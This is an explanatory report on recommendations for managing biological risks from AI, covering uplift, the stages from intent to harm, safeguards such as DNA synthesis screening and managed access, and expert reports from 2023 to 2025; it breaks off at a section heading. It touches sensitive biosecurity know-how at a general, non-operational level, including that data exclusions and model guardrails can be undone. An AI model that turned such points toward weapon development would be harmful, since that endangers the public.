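# Recommendations for managing biological risks from AI systems, and how they are revised

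## How AI could add to biological risk, and who gives advice on it

AIxBio is a common label for the overlap between artificial intelligence and the life sciences. Most work in this area is useful and fairly ordinary. Researchers use AI to predict protein structures, design drugs and vaccines, and detect outbreaks sooner. The same abilities could help someone cause an outbreak, deliberately or by accident. Since 2023, academies, research institutes, AI companies, governments and informal expert groups have published advice on how to prevent that. Their documents differ considerably in scope and authority.

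Before modern AI, people already feared that bad actors would recreate or invent dangerous biological agents. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by a National Academies expert committee for the US Department of Defense, starts from that fear and examines whether and how AI changes the danger.

### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose AI model learns from broad data and can do many kinds of tasks. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and does biological tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, learned from about 200,000 experimentally determined structures, according to the National Academies. Some documents call biological AI models biodesign tools, biological design tools or AI-enabled biological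 tools.

A general-purpose model could add to biological risk by collecting scattered published information, explaining it to a beginner and suggesting why an experiment failed. Help with failed experiments matters because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn at the bench and seldom from papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence on AI risks, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts on a question-and-answer test of troubleshooting virology protocols. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, cautions that such a score does not show that anyone could carry out an experiment from start to finish.

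Biological models could help with design. Chan and colleagues describe a series of increasingly difficult achievements: predicting what a protein looks like, improving an existing protein, designing a new one, writing a whole genome, and producing a living organism with hazardous properties. Researchers have used genome models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Nobody has published the same for a new human pathogen. A novel sequence alone would also not make an agent capable of large-scale harm, which would require several further traits at once, such as the ability to spread between people.

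The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, an open letter from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, describes two ways AI could add to biological risk. AI could lower the barriers, so that more people can do what only specialists can do now, and it could raise the ceiling, so that the worst possible outcome gets worse. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, regards lower barriers as the nearer danger and AI-assisted pathogen design as the graver one in the long term. The danger a body chooses to address first shapes most of what it recommends. The National Academies study concentrated on design and excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT, except for their possible future role as an interface to biological software.

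AI agents blur the distinction between the two kinds. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps with little supervision and can use other software. Someone who could never operate a protein-design program may be able to ask an agent in plain English to do it. Agents can also run equipment. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues describe, an OpenAI model wrote scripts that directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA correctly. Agents could also work through cloud laboratories, which run experiments automatically for researchers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), this partial automation may spread skills whose scarcity has historically hindered weapons development, although humans remain essential for oversight and for much of the work. It is unclear how much the new interfaces help novices, because there is little research on the question.

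### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available means, such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats a textbook provides hardly any uplift, because the user could have read the textbook instead.

Researchers measure how much an AI system helps by giving the same task to two groups, one with the system and one with only the internet, and comparing the results. They can report the gap as a difference or as a ratio, which can leave different impressions. If 2 people in 100 finish a task with only the internet and 6 in 100 finish it with the AI system, the success rate has tripled, but the increase is 4 percentage points and 94 people in 100 still fail.

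Researchers can't run this experiment on a real weapon, because doing so could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and the results might be harmful to publish. They instead use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue about how far success at those tasks carries over to weapons. Results so far are mixed, with larger effects on computer tasks than on laboratory work.

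Uplift also depends on who uses the AI. Chan and colleagues expect a lone individual to gain information but remain limited by skill and equipment. An organised group can pool its members' skills and put the same information to practical use. An insider at a laboratory already has access and can bypass many checks. A state programme may gain relatively little because it starts from a high level, but a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for an amateur. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people faster or mainly enables unskilled people to do work they otherwise couldn't, and a single uplift figure for a model cannot resolve this.

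### From intention to harm, and where a safeguard can act

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports no credible claim that AI models suggest new routes to a biological weapon. On that view, AI makes steps on known routes easier. Analysts therefore divide these routes into stages and ask what could interrupt each stage.

| Stage | What AI could add | Where a safeguard can act |
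|---|---|---|
| Planning | Finding and explaining published knowledge | Refusals, filters and monitoring in general-purpose models |
| Design | Proposing or altering biological sequences | Training data of biological models, and access to them |
| Acquiring materials | Advice on practical and regulatory obstacles | Checks on DNA orders, customers and equipment |
| Production | Troubleshooting, and control of automated equipment | Human approval and record-keeping in laboratories |
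| Release | Planning help, and possibly agents that are harder to detect or treat | Outbreak detection, vaccines and treatments |

Developers can first reduce the risk when they choose a model's training data. The developers of Evo 2, a large genome model, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later showed that people can partly undo this exclusion, and Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering data is not enough on its own.

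Once a model exists, its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check questions and answers. These safeguards suit chatbots much better than biological models. A genome model receives a stretch of sequence instead of a request in words, and the sequence doesn't show what the user intends, so the model has little basis for refusing. Preventing misuse of biological models therefore depends mostly on controls outside the model.

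Under managed access, a developer gives a sensitive model only to vetted users, at a level that fits their need. The developer can instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Chan and colleagues consider this choice the most consequential of all, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that runs on somebody else's computer. Open release is common in biology, where it also supports a great deal of legitimate research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23% of the leading biological tools as having high potential for misuse and found 61.5% of those fully open. The study assessed only 57 tools in detail, so these percentages represent about 13 high-risk tools, of which about eight were fully open. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

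A digital biological design does no harm until somebody makes it. Most laboratories that need synthetic DNA order it from a company, which can check who the customer is and compare the order with known sequences of concern (genetic sequences that may contribute to disease or toxicity). Governments have begun to write rules for these checks, known as synthesis screening. Benchtop machines weaken screening because they let laboratories make DNA themselves, without an outside company seeing the order. Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build screening into the machines.

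If all of this fails, health agencies can still detect an outbreak early, for example by testing wastewater, and respond with vaccines and drugs. These measures work the same way whether or not AI contributed to the outbreak.

A different party controls each of these points, so an AI company cannot inspect DNA orders and a DNA company has no say over training data. The field therefore prefers defence in depth, which means using several safeguards together so that others still work if one fails. Steph Guerra, lead author of a plan of this type from the research institute RAND, was fairly calm about the present danger in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), saying that AI is advancing very fast in biology but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

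### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure or release, and biosecurity means preventing theft, misuse and deliberate release. (In farming, "biosecurity" often means keeping out pests and animal diseases instead.) The glossary in INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) takes both definitions from World Health Organization guidance and extends them to AI, so that biosafety includes preventing accidents caused by a model's made-up answers, and biosecurity includes preventing the theft of model weights or sensitive biological data.

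Accidents and deliberate misuse need different measures because the people involved want different things. Researchers want to avoid accidents and will generally follow a sensible procedure, so training, containment and a human check before a machine carries out a risky step can achieve a lot. Someone who intends harm will lie on the order form and try another supplier if the first one refuses. Measures against misuse have to work on people who are actively trying to get around them, which is why the recommendations so often include identity checks, limits on access and records that investigators can use.

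A measure that helps with one problem may do nothing for the other. Vetting users keeps out impostors, but it doesn't help when an honest scientist gives an automated laboratory a badly chosen goal and the system produces something hazardous while pursuing it. Chan and colleagues raise this possibility but know of no actual case. Detection and response help with both problems. They also help against natural outbreaks, so money spent on them would not be wasted if the AI threat turned out smaller than people fear. The National Academies committee points out that natural outbreaks happen all the time, whereas accidental and deliberate events have been rare.

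### The kinds of document, and what force they have

A meeting summary is the least formal kind of advice. In January 2026 RAND and the organisation Helena brought 22 people to Washington for two days and asked small teams to devise safeguards. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the teams produced. Such a summary is good evidence of which ideas were in circulation, but it doesn't commit anyone to them. The National Academies state that the opinions in their own workshop proceedings belong to the participants who voiced them, and that neither the other participants nor the institution endorses them.

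An endorsed list of recommendations goes further because organisations put their names to it. The INHR list of December 2025 came out of a dialogue among Chinese, American and other experts, and fourteen organisations endorsed it, including INHR's own Geneva arm. It represents the views of those fourteen, and the governments it is addressed to have no duty to reply.

People usually sign open letters as individuals. The signatories of the NTI statement include university scientists, a former prime minister of New Zealand and employees of an AI company and a DNA company, with their affiliations listed "for identification only". A letter can gather a wide range of people quickly, but it is usually vague as a result. This one calls for governments, industry and others to develop guardrails together but doesn't specify them; NTI published its recommended actions separately.

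Disclaimers of this sort appear throughout the literature. The most common wording is that a text does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants. People from governments and companies often attend meetings in a personal capacity, since they have no authority to commit their employers, and a few people usually do the drafting. A participant may agree with most of a list but object to some items, so an attendance list is not evidence of support for a particular recommendation. In the INHR case, the endorsers and the participants are different groups. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, co-hosted the dialogue and its experts helped with the drafting, but it has a policy of not endorsing such documents. A biosafety centre at Tianjin University and a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University both endorsed the text, but this does not mean that China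 and the United States agreed on it.

A consensus study has more authority than any of these. The National Academies are private institutions that advise the US government, and for their 2025 study they appointed a committee of twelve, who served as individuals. Outside experts reviewed the draft but were not asked to endorse its conclusions. The National Academies do not release such a report, even to its sponsor, until it has passed review. The released report represents the position of the institution as well as the committee, but it is still only advice. The academies also publish rapid expert consultations, which represent only their authors' views and contain no policy recommendations.

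AI developers also write their own policies. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model must receive stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These policies have a more direct effect than expert letters because the company that writes the policy also controls the model. But the company also judges its own compliance and can rewrite the policy.

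Only governments can make binding rules, and those rules bind different parties. The European Union requires providers of general-purpose models that it considers a systemic risk to evaluate the models, test them against attack and report serious incidents. A US executive order directs federal agencies, and a 2023 order led the Department of Defense to commission the academies' study. Other rules restrict funding. In July 2026 the US government barred federal support for certain dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger traits. Such a ban does not by itself stop a laboratory that takes no federal funds.

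The main international rule is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975 that bans biological weapons. The ban applies however a weapon was designed, but the treaty has no body to verify that its members comply. Inspectors would also find files and DNA harder to check than nuclear material. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* says that the convention predates current AI and is poorly suited to the problems AI raises.

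## 2023 and 2024: the first expert meetings

The first recommendations on AIxBio came out of interviews and private meetings in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Few experiments were available, and the recommendations relied mainly on expert opinion. Their judgements of what AI can do apply to the models of 2023 and 2024.

### Helena and the Bellagio meeting

Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems, came to the subject through a dispute over DEEP VZN, a $125 million virus-hunting programme backed by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The programme aimed to collect wildlife samples in Africa, Asia and Latin America, characterise up to 12,000 new viruses and publish their genomes, so that health agencies would know about dangerous viruses before they reached people. Critics, including Helena, feared that as technology improved, many more people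 would be able to misuse the published genomes. USAID ended the programme in July 2023, citing a change in priorities, so it is unclear how much the critics influenced the decision. Helena's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2024) describes the questions the programme raised as the foundation of the later work on AI.

Starting in January 2023, Helena spent six months consulting nearly 100 experts from academia, government, technology, public health and business. It also brought senior people from industry, government, think tanks and universities to the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy for two and a half days. Many of them held government posts and spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. Mark Dybul, a physician and Helena member, then wrote a chairperson's statement with input from the attendees, and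 a group of experts endorsed it publicly. Outsiders can't tell which officials agreed with which parts of the statement.

About half of Dybul's recommendations would have made sense without AI. For AI itself, he wanted governments to set up public-private task forces at the highest executive level, with technical working groups under them and funding arrangements that would protect them from undue influence. He was less definite about AI models, and wanted the task forces to consider whether and how to control access to powerful ones, perhaps by making developers verify their customers. The working groups would develop tests and look at legal liability. He also wanted mandatory screening of DNA orders, with methods that would cover benchtop machines, as well as stricter oversight of research on enhanced pathogens, regular safety reviews by research funders, and more investment in early warning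 and outbreak response.

The evidence about chatbots was weak. Helena cites an exercise in which a chatbot guided graduate students through the planning stage for a pandemic pathogen in an hour. It concedes that the instructions would not have enabled an untrained person to make one, and that the students might have found the same information without AI, given more time and training. The exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show that the students did better with the chatbot than they would have without it.

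Helena also claims that the statement influenced US executive orders on AI, Senate testimony and the report that NTI published that autumn. NTI does cite Dybul in its later work. Helena's only evidence that the statement influenced the executive order of October 2023 is a link to the order itself.

### The NTI report of October 2023

*The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) drew on structured interviews with more than 30 experts and an online workshop in August. NTI released the report as governments prepared to meet at the UK's AI Safety Summit. The five authors did not seek consensus among the experts. Most of the report describes the experts' views, but the recommendations are the authors' own.

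The experts agreed that AI would let a wider range of people engineer biology and that this carried some risk. They disagreed about how large the risk was and which tools posed most of it. Several thought that a chatbot could quickly bring a newcomer to the level of understanding of an undergraduate or even a doctoral student. Others doubted that it offered much more than a search engine or a video of somebody doing the work. Experts who asked the chatbots technical questions found the answers imprecise. The chatbots also invented facts, which a novice would struggle to notice. Some AI experts expected developers to reduce this problem greatly within five years.

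Carter and colleagues concluded that a language model could teach a beginner about known pathogens but was unlikely to produce a design that wasn't already in the literature. They thought biodesign tools might produce new designs, including some more harmful than anything found in nature, but the tools still needed skilled users, and nobody knew whether they would ever be able to design something as complex as a whole pathogen. Some of these conclusions are now out of date. A later chatbot outscored most specialists on a troubleshooting test, and genome models have since generated working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria.

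The authors made six recommendations.

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| An international "AI-Bio Forum" | Developers and biosecurity experts share methods, look out for new risks and establish norms |
| More agile national governance | Much faster rule-making, and policy developed together with outside AI experts |
| Promising model guardrails, at scale | Developers test models, limit harmful outputs, control access and let users report hazards |
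| A research programme on further guardrails | Studies of how to control access to biodesign tools, computing power and data |
| Stronger controls where digital designs become physical | Legally required DNA screening, and customer checks by more kinds of supplier |
| AI tools for pandemic preparedness | More investment by governments and development banks in early detection and rapid response |

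The list separates guardrails that developers could already use, mostly for chatbots, from those that still needed research, mostly for biodesign tools. Many biodesign tools were free to download, and nobody had worked out how to control access to them without hindering ordinary research.

The recommendation on agile governance is the vaguest of the six. Carter and colleagues suggested, among other things, that governments could explicitly empower non-governmental bodies that can act faster than ministries. This would again raise the problem of undue influence that worried Dybul, because many of the people who know most about AI models work for the companies that sell them.

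The paper's recommendations on DNA orders were more concrete. They included screening software that estimates what a sequence does, since AI tools could design sequences unlike any known threat. The paper also recommended that contract laboratories, cloud laboratories and sellers of laboratory robots check their customers.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined which tools matter in a report also from October 2023. The report follows the development of a biological weapon from intention to release and identifies the steps where AI could help. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose explain that they wanted a more specific account of the danger because people who lack one can overstate the threat as easily as miss it. They also sorted biological tools by capability, maturity and which uses carry a high risk of misuse.

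At the end of November the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hosted about 50 people, including staff of six leading AI companies and officials from the White House and several agencies, to discuss what the law should require of very capable models. Like NTI's workshop, the meeting was for sharing views, and the resulting report represents only the Center's position. The Center (2023) wrote that it was still unclear how far large general-purpose models would lower the barriers to making biological weapons, and advised the government to keep assessing the threat so that regulation would fit it. It also called for a permanent public-private forum for sharing information on biosecurity. Within half a year, three organisations had asked for some kind of standing body, although Dybul's would have been attached to governments and NTI's was to be international.

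### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI began building its forum itself. In early June 2024 it gathered more than 25 experts in Cambridge, England, to discuss a research agenda for protecting AI tools in biology, the design of the forum, and pilot projects for biodesign tools. NTI reported that the participants supported its efforts to establish the forum, but their support is only modest evidence of wider demand because NTI had chosen the topic and written the discussion papers.

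NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* explains the reasoning behind the project. A few mostly Western governments and companies had led the work on AI safeguards, but an outbreak would cross national borders. One participant said that a country needs years of investment before it can benefit from AI, whereas "the risks will come for free". NTI therefore wanted members from richer and poorer countries, whatever the state of their AI industries. The Forum would develop a shared view of risks and benefits, guide a research agenda, and distribute tools and good practices.

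NTI compared seven existing organisations before it settled on a structure. For the first few years it preferred an independent body similar to the World Economic Forum or IBBIS, an organisation for biosecurity in science that NTI had helped to establish. It considered several options for the longer term:

- A United Nations agency, on the model of the one for civil aviation, would have the most authority with governments. The aviation agency takes about two years to develop a standard, which NTI thought too slow for AI.
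- An independent organisation could move faster but would have less influence over global norms.
- Joining the Partnership on AI, an existing non-profit, would bring ready-made contacts with developers. The Partnership did not focus on biosecurity and might carry little weight with many governments.

NTI thought countries were unlikely to agree on a new UN body. It considered an independent Forum, supported by a growing group of willing states, more feasible, and hoped to separate the Forum from NTI within two to three years.

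Sharing safeguards through a forum also raises a secrecy problem, because details that help one developer protect a model could help someone else get around the protection. Companies may also regard these details as trade secrets. NTI left the rules for sharing them to be decided at the first meetings.

Two working groups met online that autumn, one on guardrails for biodesign tools and the other on evaluating models and spotting new risks. Nikki Teran, writing for NTI, said more than 50 experts took part in the two sessions. The evaluation group wanted standard tests and outside evaluators. One participant said there were some arguments that the risks from AI would be much greater once neighbouring fields such as laboratory automation had developed further. NTI later developed its open *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* with the Forum.

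### How NTI's list passed to another body

The Global Health Security Agenda is a partnership of nearly 70 countries, along with international and non-governmental organisations, that works to prevent and detect outbreaks. In 2024 its biosafety and biosecurity group, APP3, published the *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*, which addresses AI and other emerging technologies. The statement calls for urgent action to implement the NTI report's recommendations and repeats all six headings almost word for word. It also supports World Health Organization guidance and the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines for scientists.

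APP3 copied NTI's recommendation to research guardrail options but dropped the words "for which open questions remain". It also left out the explanations under each heading, so a reader would learn that governance should be "radically new" but not what that might mean.

The APP3 statement repeated six headings that five authors had written on their own responsibility, this time under the name of a partnership of nearly 70 countries. This gave the headings a wider audience and probably more weight with health ministries, but it added no evidence, because the statement contains no new assessment of the options. APP3 describes itself as a collection of experts and leaders, and its statement does not bind the member countries. NTI and APP3 are therefore best counted as one source of support for an AI-Bio Forum.

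### Guardrails for biodesign tools

In November 2024, NTI returned to the unsolved part of its list with *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024). Carter and colleagues interviewed more than 20 people and refined the findings at a workshop. Participants included staff of Google DeepMind, DNA companies and protein-design groups, but the recommendations are again the authors' alone. Carter and colleagues define a guardrail as a measure associated with the model itself, at any point from its conception to its release. They concentrated on protein design tools, the most developed kind.

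The simplest guardrail is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, did with viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. Many of the experts doubted that this would work, because a design tool has to perform well on proteins it has never encountered and may infer what was left out. The developers of OpenFold, a model that predicts protein structures, had left out broad groups of protein shapes and found only a limited effect on the model's performance on those shapes. Some interviewees also worried that a smaller dataset would make a tool worse at everything. Carter and colleagues still thought it worthwhile for a developer to test the approach by training the same tool with and without data on viruses and toxins. At least one interviewee wanted such work done only in private or classified settings, since the results might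 draw attention to tools that people had considered harmless.

Developers could also train a model to avoid certain outputs. In adversarial training, a model learns to produce good designs for harmless inputs and nothing useful for risky ones. In selective prediction, a separate part of the model decides whether to answer at all. But someone first has to specify what counts as risky, and no such specification existed for proteins. Experts didn't agree on what it should contain, and a thorough one might help an attacker.

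Screening uses software outside the model to compare each input or output with a database of worrying sequences, structures or functions, then flag a match or refuse the request. DNA companies already do something similar, and Carter and colleagues wanted them to share their experience with tool developers. The database would have to be widely available for many small developers to use it, which again raises the danger of informing the wrong people. Scientists also can't reliably predict what a protein does from its sequence, so Carter and colleagues suggested starting with families of sequences that perform the same harmful function. They wanted to try the system in a company that designs proteins for paying clients, because such a company has a strong financial reason to fill every order.

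The experts were much more supportive of metadata. A biodesign tool would attach a cryptographically signed record to each design, showing which tool made it, what data the user supplied and what changes they made. A DNA company that received an unfamiliar sequence could then get some idea of what the designer was trying to do. Scientists might also welcome the record because it would help them track and attribute designs. Its security value would depend on DNA companies using it and on users being unable to disguise their purpose, and the proposed pilot would test both. By the autumn, one of the Forum's working groups had reported that a project on metadata standards was under way.

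All of these guardrails are weak in a fully open tool because users can remove them or retrain the model. Carter and colleagues therefore paired them with managed access, although they knew that many academics would resist it. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in 2024 without its source code, researchers protested, and Google DeepMind promised to release more, including the model's weights. Carter and colleagues also mentioned research on tools that would stop working if someone removed the guardrail. Such tools could be released openly with some protection, but the approach needed further development and testing.

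### The call for national rules

NTI's pilot projects depended on developers volunteering. In August 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argued in *AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science*, that governments should make safety evaluations compulsory for the most advanced biological models. Protein designers had recently published voluntary commitments to test their models before release and to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed these commitments but pointed out that nobody relies on voluntary ethics alone to protect people in medical experiments or to contain Ebola virus in laboratories. Model developers are under pressure to publish quickly and lack expertise in biosecurity, and at the time they had no standard tests to use.

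The proposed rules were narrow. They would initially apply to models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations. They would also cover models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible, such as new data linking viral genes to pandemic spread. A US federal agency would commission an independent evaluation before a model's release and could impose restrictions if the results warranted them, with a presumption in favour of openness. Evaluators would use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks and set the thresholds for concern in advance. The rules would apply to both private companies and federally funded laboratories.

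Bloomfield and colleagues started with the United States because many developers of biological models work there. Of the 59 publications on biological models they checked, 58% had at least one US-based author, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power. They also wanted other countries to adopt similar rules. They supported mandatory DNA screening but did not think it would be enough by itself.

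Views on how urgent this was depended on what people thought AI could do. Some politicians were very worried. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), published the same month by the Center for a New American Security, cites Vice President Kamala Harris, who feared that biological weapons made with AI's help might threaten humanity's survival. Many specialists were less worried. According to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, experts from OpenAI, RAND and elsewhere held that the language models available then did not increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, partly because there was too little data to train them. Bloomfield and colleagues accepted that biological models might not yet help much in making a new pandemic pathogen either, but they wanted rules anyway because the ingredients for a far more dangerous model "may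 already exist or soon will".

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, disagreed. She argued at an event in Washington that making biological weapons is very complicated and that governments should understand what the models can do before regulating them. Anita Cicero, who co-wrote the *Science* article, answered that people should listen to what AI developers expect of the next generation of models.

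Ouagrham-Gormley was right that evidence was lacking. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that Los Alamos National Laboratory had only begun in July 2024 to assess how OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks such as growing cells. But the models were changing quickly, and the following year Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger safeguards.

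## 2025: how experts judged the danger

More evidence became available in 2025, but the disagreement over how soon governments should act continued. The US National Academies published a fairly reassuring study of biological AI models. Two researchers at RAND warned that general-purpose models could already help someone develop a biological weapon, and in July a group of experts signed a statement that put the worst case within a few years. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different models and different kinds of harm.

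### The National Academies on biological models

The presidential order behind the study called for the National Academies to consider how AI-enabled biological design tools and their training data could increase or reduce biosecurity risks. The main concern was transmissible agents that could cause an epidemic or a pandemic.

The committee's answer depended on how complicated the design was. Existing tools can design simple molecules, including toxins. They are much worse at predicting how a pathogen causes disease, and are far from being able to design a new pathogen that can copy itself, according to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a University of Virginia commentary on the study. The commentary also describes laboratory facilities and expertise as a major bottleneck, regardless of progress in computing. One committee member described the truth as "neither so dire nor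 so utopian" in a piece for The Connected Ideas Project.

Differences in the available data explain much of this. Biologists have good collections of protein sequences and structures, so models of proteins work well. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), from the same series of commentaries, reports that well-curated datasets are scarce in most other areas. A model can't learn what makes a virus spread if nobody has collected the relevant measurements. The committee therefore treated new datasets as an early sign of new abilities, and recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute watch for them under an "if-then" strategy.

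| If this appears | Then do this |
|---|---|
| Clear links between viral sequences and severity of disease | Evaluate whether AI models can predict or design that severity |
| Reliable collections of viral genomes linked to data on outbreaks | Look for new models of transmissibility that could help design threats |
| Models that infer from sequence data how pathogens spread and cause disease | Watch for attempts to make existing pathogens worse |
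| Models that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate | Assess the risk of weapons development |

With this approach, nobody has to guess years ahead which model will be dangerous, and vaccine researchers can carry on in the meantime. But every "then" in the table is a request to evaluate or monitor something. The examples don't commit anyone to restrict a dataset or a model, so they are much weaker than the compulsory evaluations Bloomfield and colleagues proposed the year before. They also require an agency to notice the trigger in time, which is difficult when so many biological models are open.

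The last condition in the table may already be partly met, because researchers have used genome models to make viruses that infect bacteria. Only some of the designs worked, so whether this counts depends on what "predictably" means. It also depends on whether a virus that is harmless to people should prompt a review of weapons risk. The condition is worded so loosely that whoever monitors it has to decide.

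### RAND's warning about general-purpose models

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey studied the models that the Academies had left out. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they conclude that existing models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They posted a first version in June. By the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, they had shown that commercially available models could help with a difficult stage of work on poliovirus.

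Brent and McKelvey's conclusion was alarming, but their main recommendation was modest. They wanted better benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) that would divide weapons development into its essential elements and check how well a model could guide someone through each. Developers could use the results to make models safer before release. Brent and McKelvey added that even with better tests, broader measures might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe.

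RAND had published a less alarming result a year earlier. In that exercise, teams planned a biological attack with either a language model and the internet or the internet alone, and experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The two results are compatible, because examples of a chatbot giving good guidance don't show how much it helps beyond the internet alone, which is what the earlier exercise measured.

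Much of the difference between the Academies' judgment and that of Brent and McKelvey comes from the kind of AI model each considered. Poliovirus already exists and scientists know its sequence, so nobody has to design it. A chatbot could be very helpful to someone working with a known virus even if no biological model could invent a new one. The Academies also concentrated on new threats that could cause a pandemic, while Brent and McKelvey concentrated on what a motivated person could do with help from a chatbot.

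After allowing for this, some disagreement remains about how much a chatbot can help a beginner with laboratory work. The Academies believed that practical work is a major bottleneck whatever the software can do, which would mean that good written guidance won't get a beginner very far. That bottleneck is weaker than they believed if a chatbot can talk a beginner through the work. A trial to test this was under way by the summer of 2025.

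### Paris, Washington and an open statement

Before the trial, RAND and NTI asked experts for their views at a workshop in Paris on 11 February 2025, held alongside the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on AI policy. The workshop's roughly 25 participants were policymakers, technical experts and people from public bodies and companies. They came from advanced industrial economies, so the group was less varied than NTI wanted for its Forum.

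The participants wanted governments to move from broad scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. Like the Academies, they favoured if-then thresholds, but with greater consequences than in the Academies' examples. According to RAND's summary, thresholds are meant to bring in safeguards promptly, even when nobody can quantify the overall risk. AI developers' capability thresholds follow a similar logic. The group also wanted safe substitute tasks for testing both general-purpose and biological models, and ways for AI companies and biosecurity specialists to share information without exposing private data.

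The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute, two non-profits that work on global risks, hosted a roundtable in Washington on 12 June, the day Brent and McKelvey posted their first version. More than 50 experts from universities, industry and government attended, including staff from two congressional offices and officials from a national commission on biotechnology. They received three background papers in advance, one by a Future of Life Institute employee. The institute also paid for the event, so it had some influence over how the discussion began.

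The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk, but agreed much less about how quickly. Some emphasised that AI could help beginners, and others that it could extend what skilled users can do. Others cautioned that the need for laboratory skill, variable experimental results and poor data still held everyone back. According to the report, many of the most serious routes to harm remain speculative.

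Its most useful finding came from one participant, who pointed out that research influencing policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and had tested models created in 2022, so decision-makers were judging current systems by results from systems three years older. The participants didn't want policymakers to assume that impressive answers from models would lead to real-world ability, or that current obstacles would last.

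The experts were more confident about what to do. They favoured defence in depth, emphasising measures outside the model such as DNA screening and outbreak detection. Detection is difficult in practice. The FAS report cites BioWatch, a US programme that samples city air for biological agents and has repeatedly raised false alarms over natural microbes.

FAS then drew up five policy options, based on the discussion and its own later analysis. They include a government programme to measure uplift quickly and repeatedly, research funding, stronger DNA screening and managed access to risky capabilities. The participants did not endorse the options, which FAS published in January 2026, seven months after the meeting.

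More than 35 experts initially signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* of July 2025. NTI left it open for others to sign, and one version lists 40 signatories. They came from several continents and included researchers at Tsinghua and Tianjin universities in China and at institutions in Nigeria and India.

The experts worried most that a skilled attacker could use biological AI tools to design and release an agent much more dangerous than anything in nature. This could be as damaging as COVID-19 or far worse. NTI says it "could be feasible within the next few years" if nobody develops sufficient safeguards, though it says the timeline is uncertain. It adds that AI could possibly help an agent escape detection, resist treatment or pass DNA screening. If defences weakened in this way, biological weapons might appeal more to those who now see little use for them.

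The Academies' committee could agree with nearly all of this, because it described what tools could do in 2025, while the signatories described what they might do later if safeguards failed to keep up. The wording, such as "could be feasible", is also cautious enough that someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% could both sign.

Some of the 40 signatories had ties to NTI, so the signatures should not be counted as 40 independent assessments. They included Sarah Carter and Nicole Wheeler, who led the writing of NTI's 2023 and 2024 reports, as well as NTI staff and people who had worked with its Forum. The statement is good evidence that respected specialists in several countries wanted action, but it contains no new measurement of the danger.

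### A trial with 153 novices

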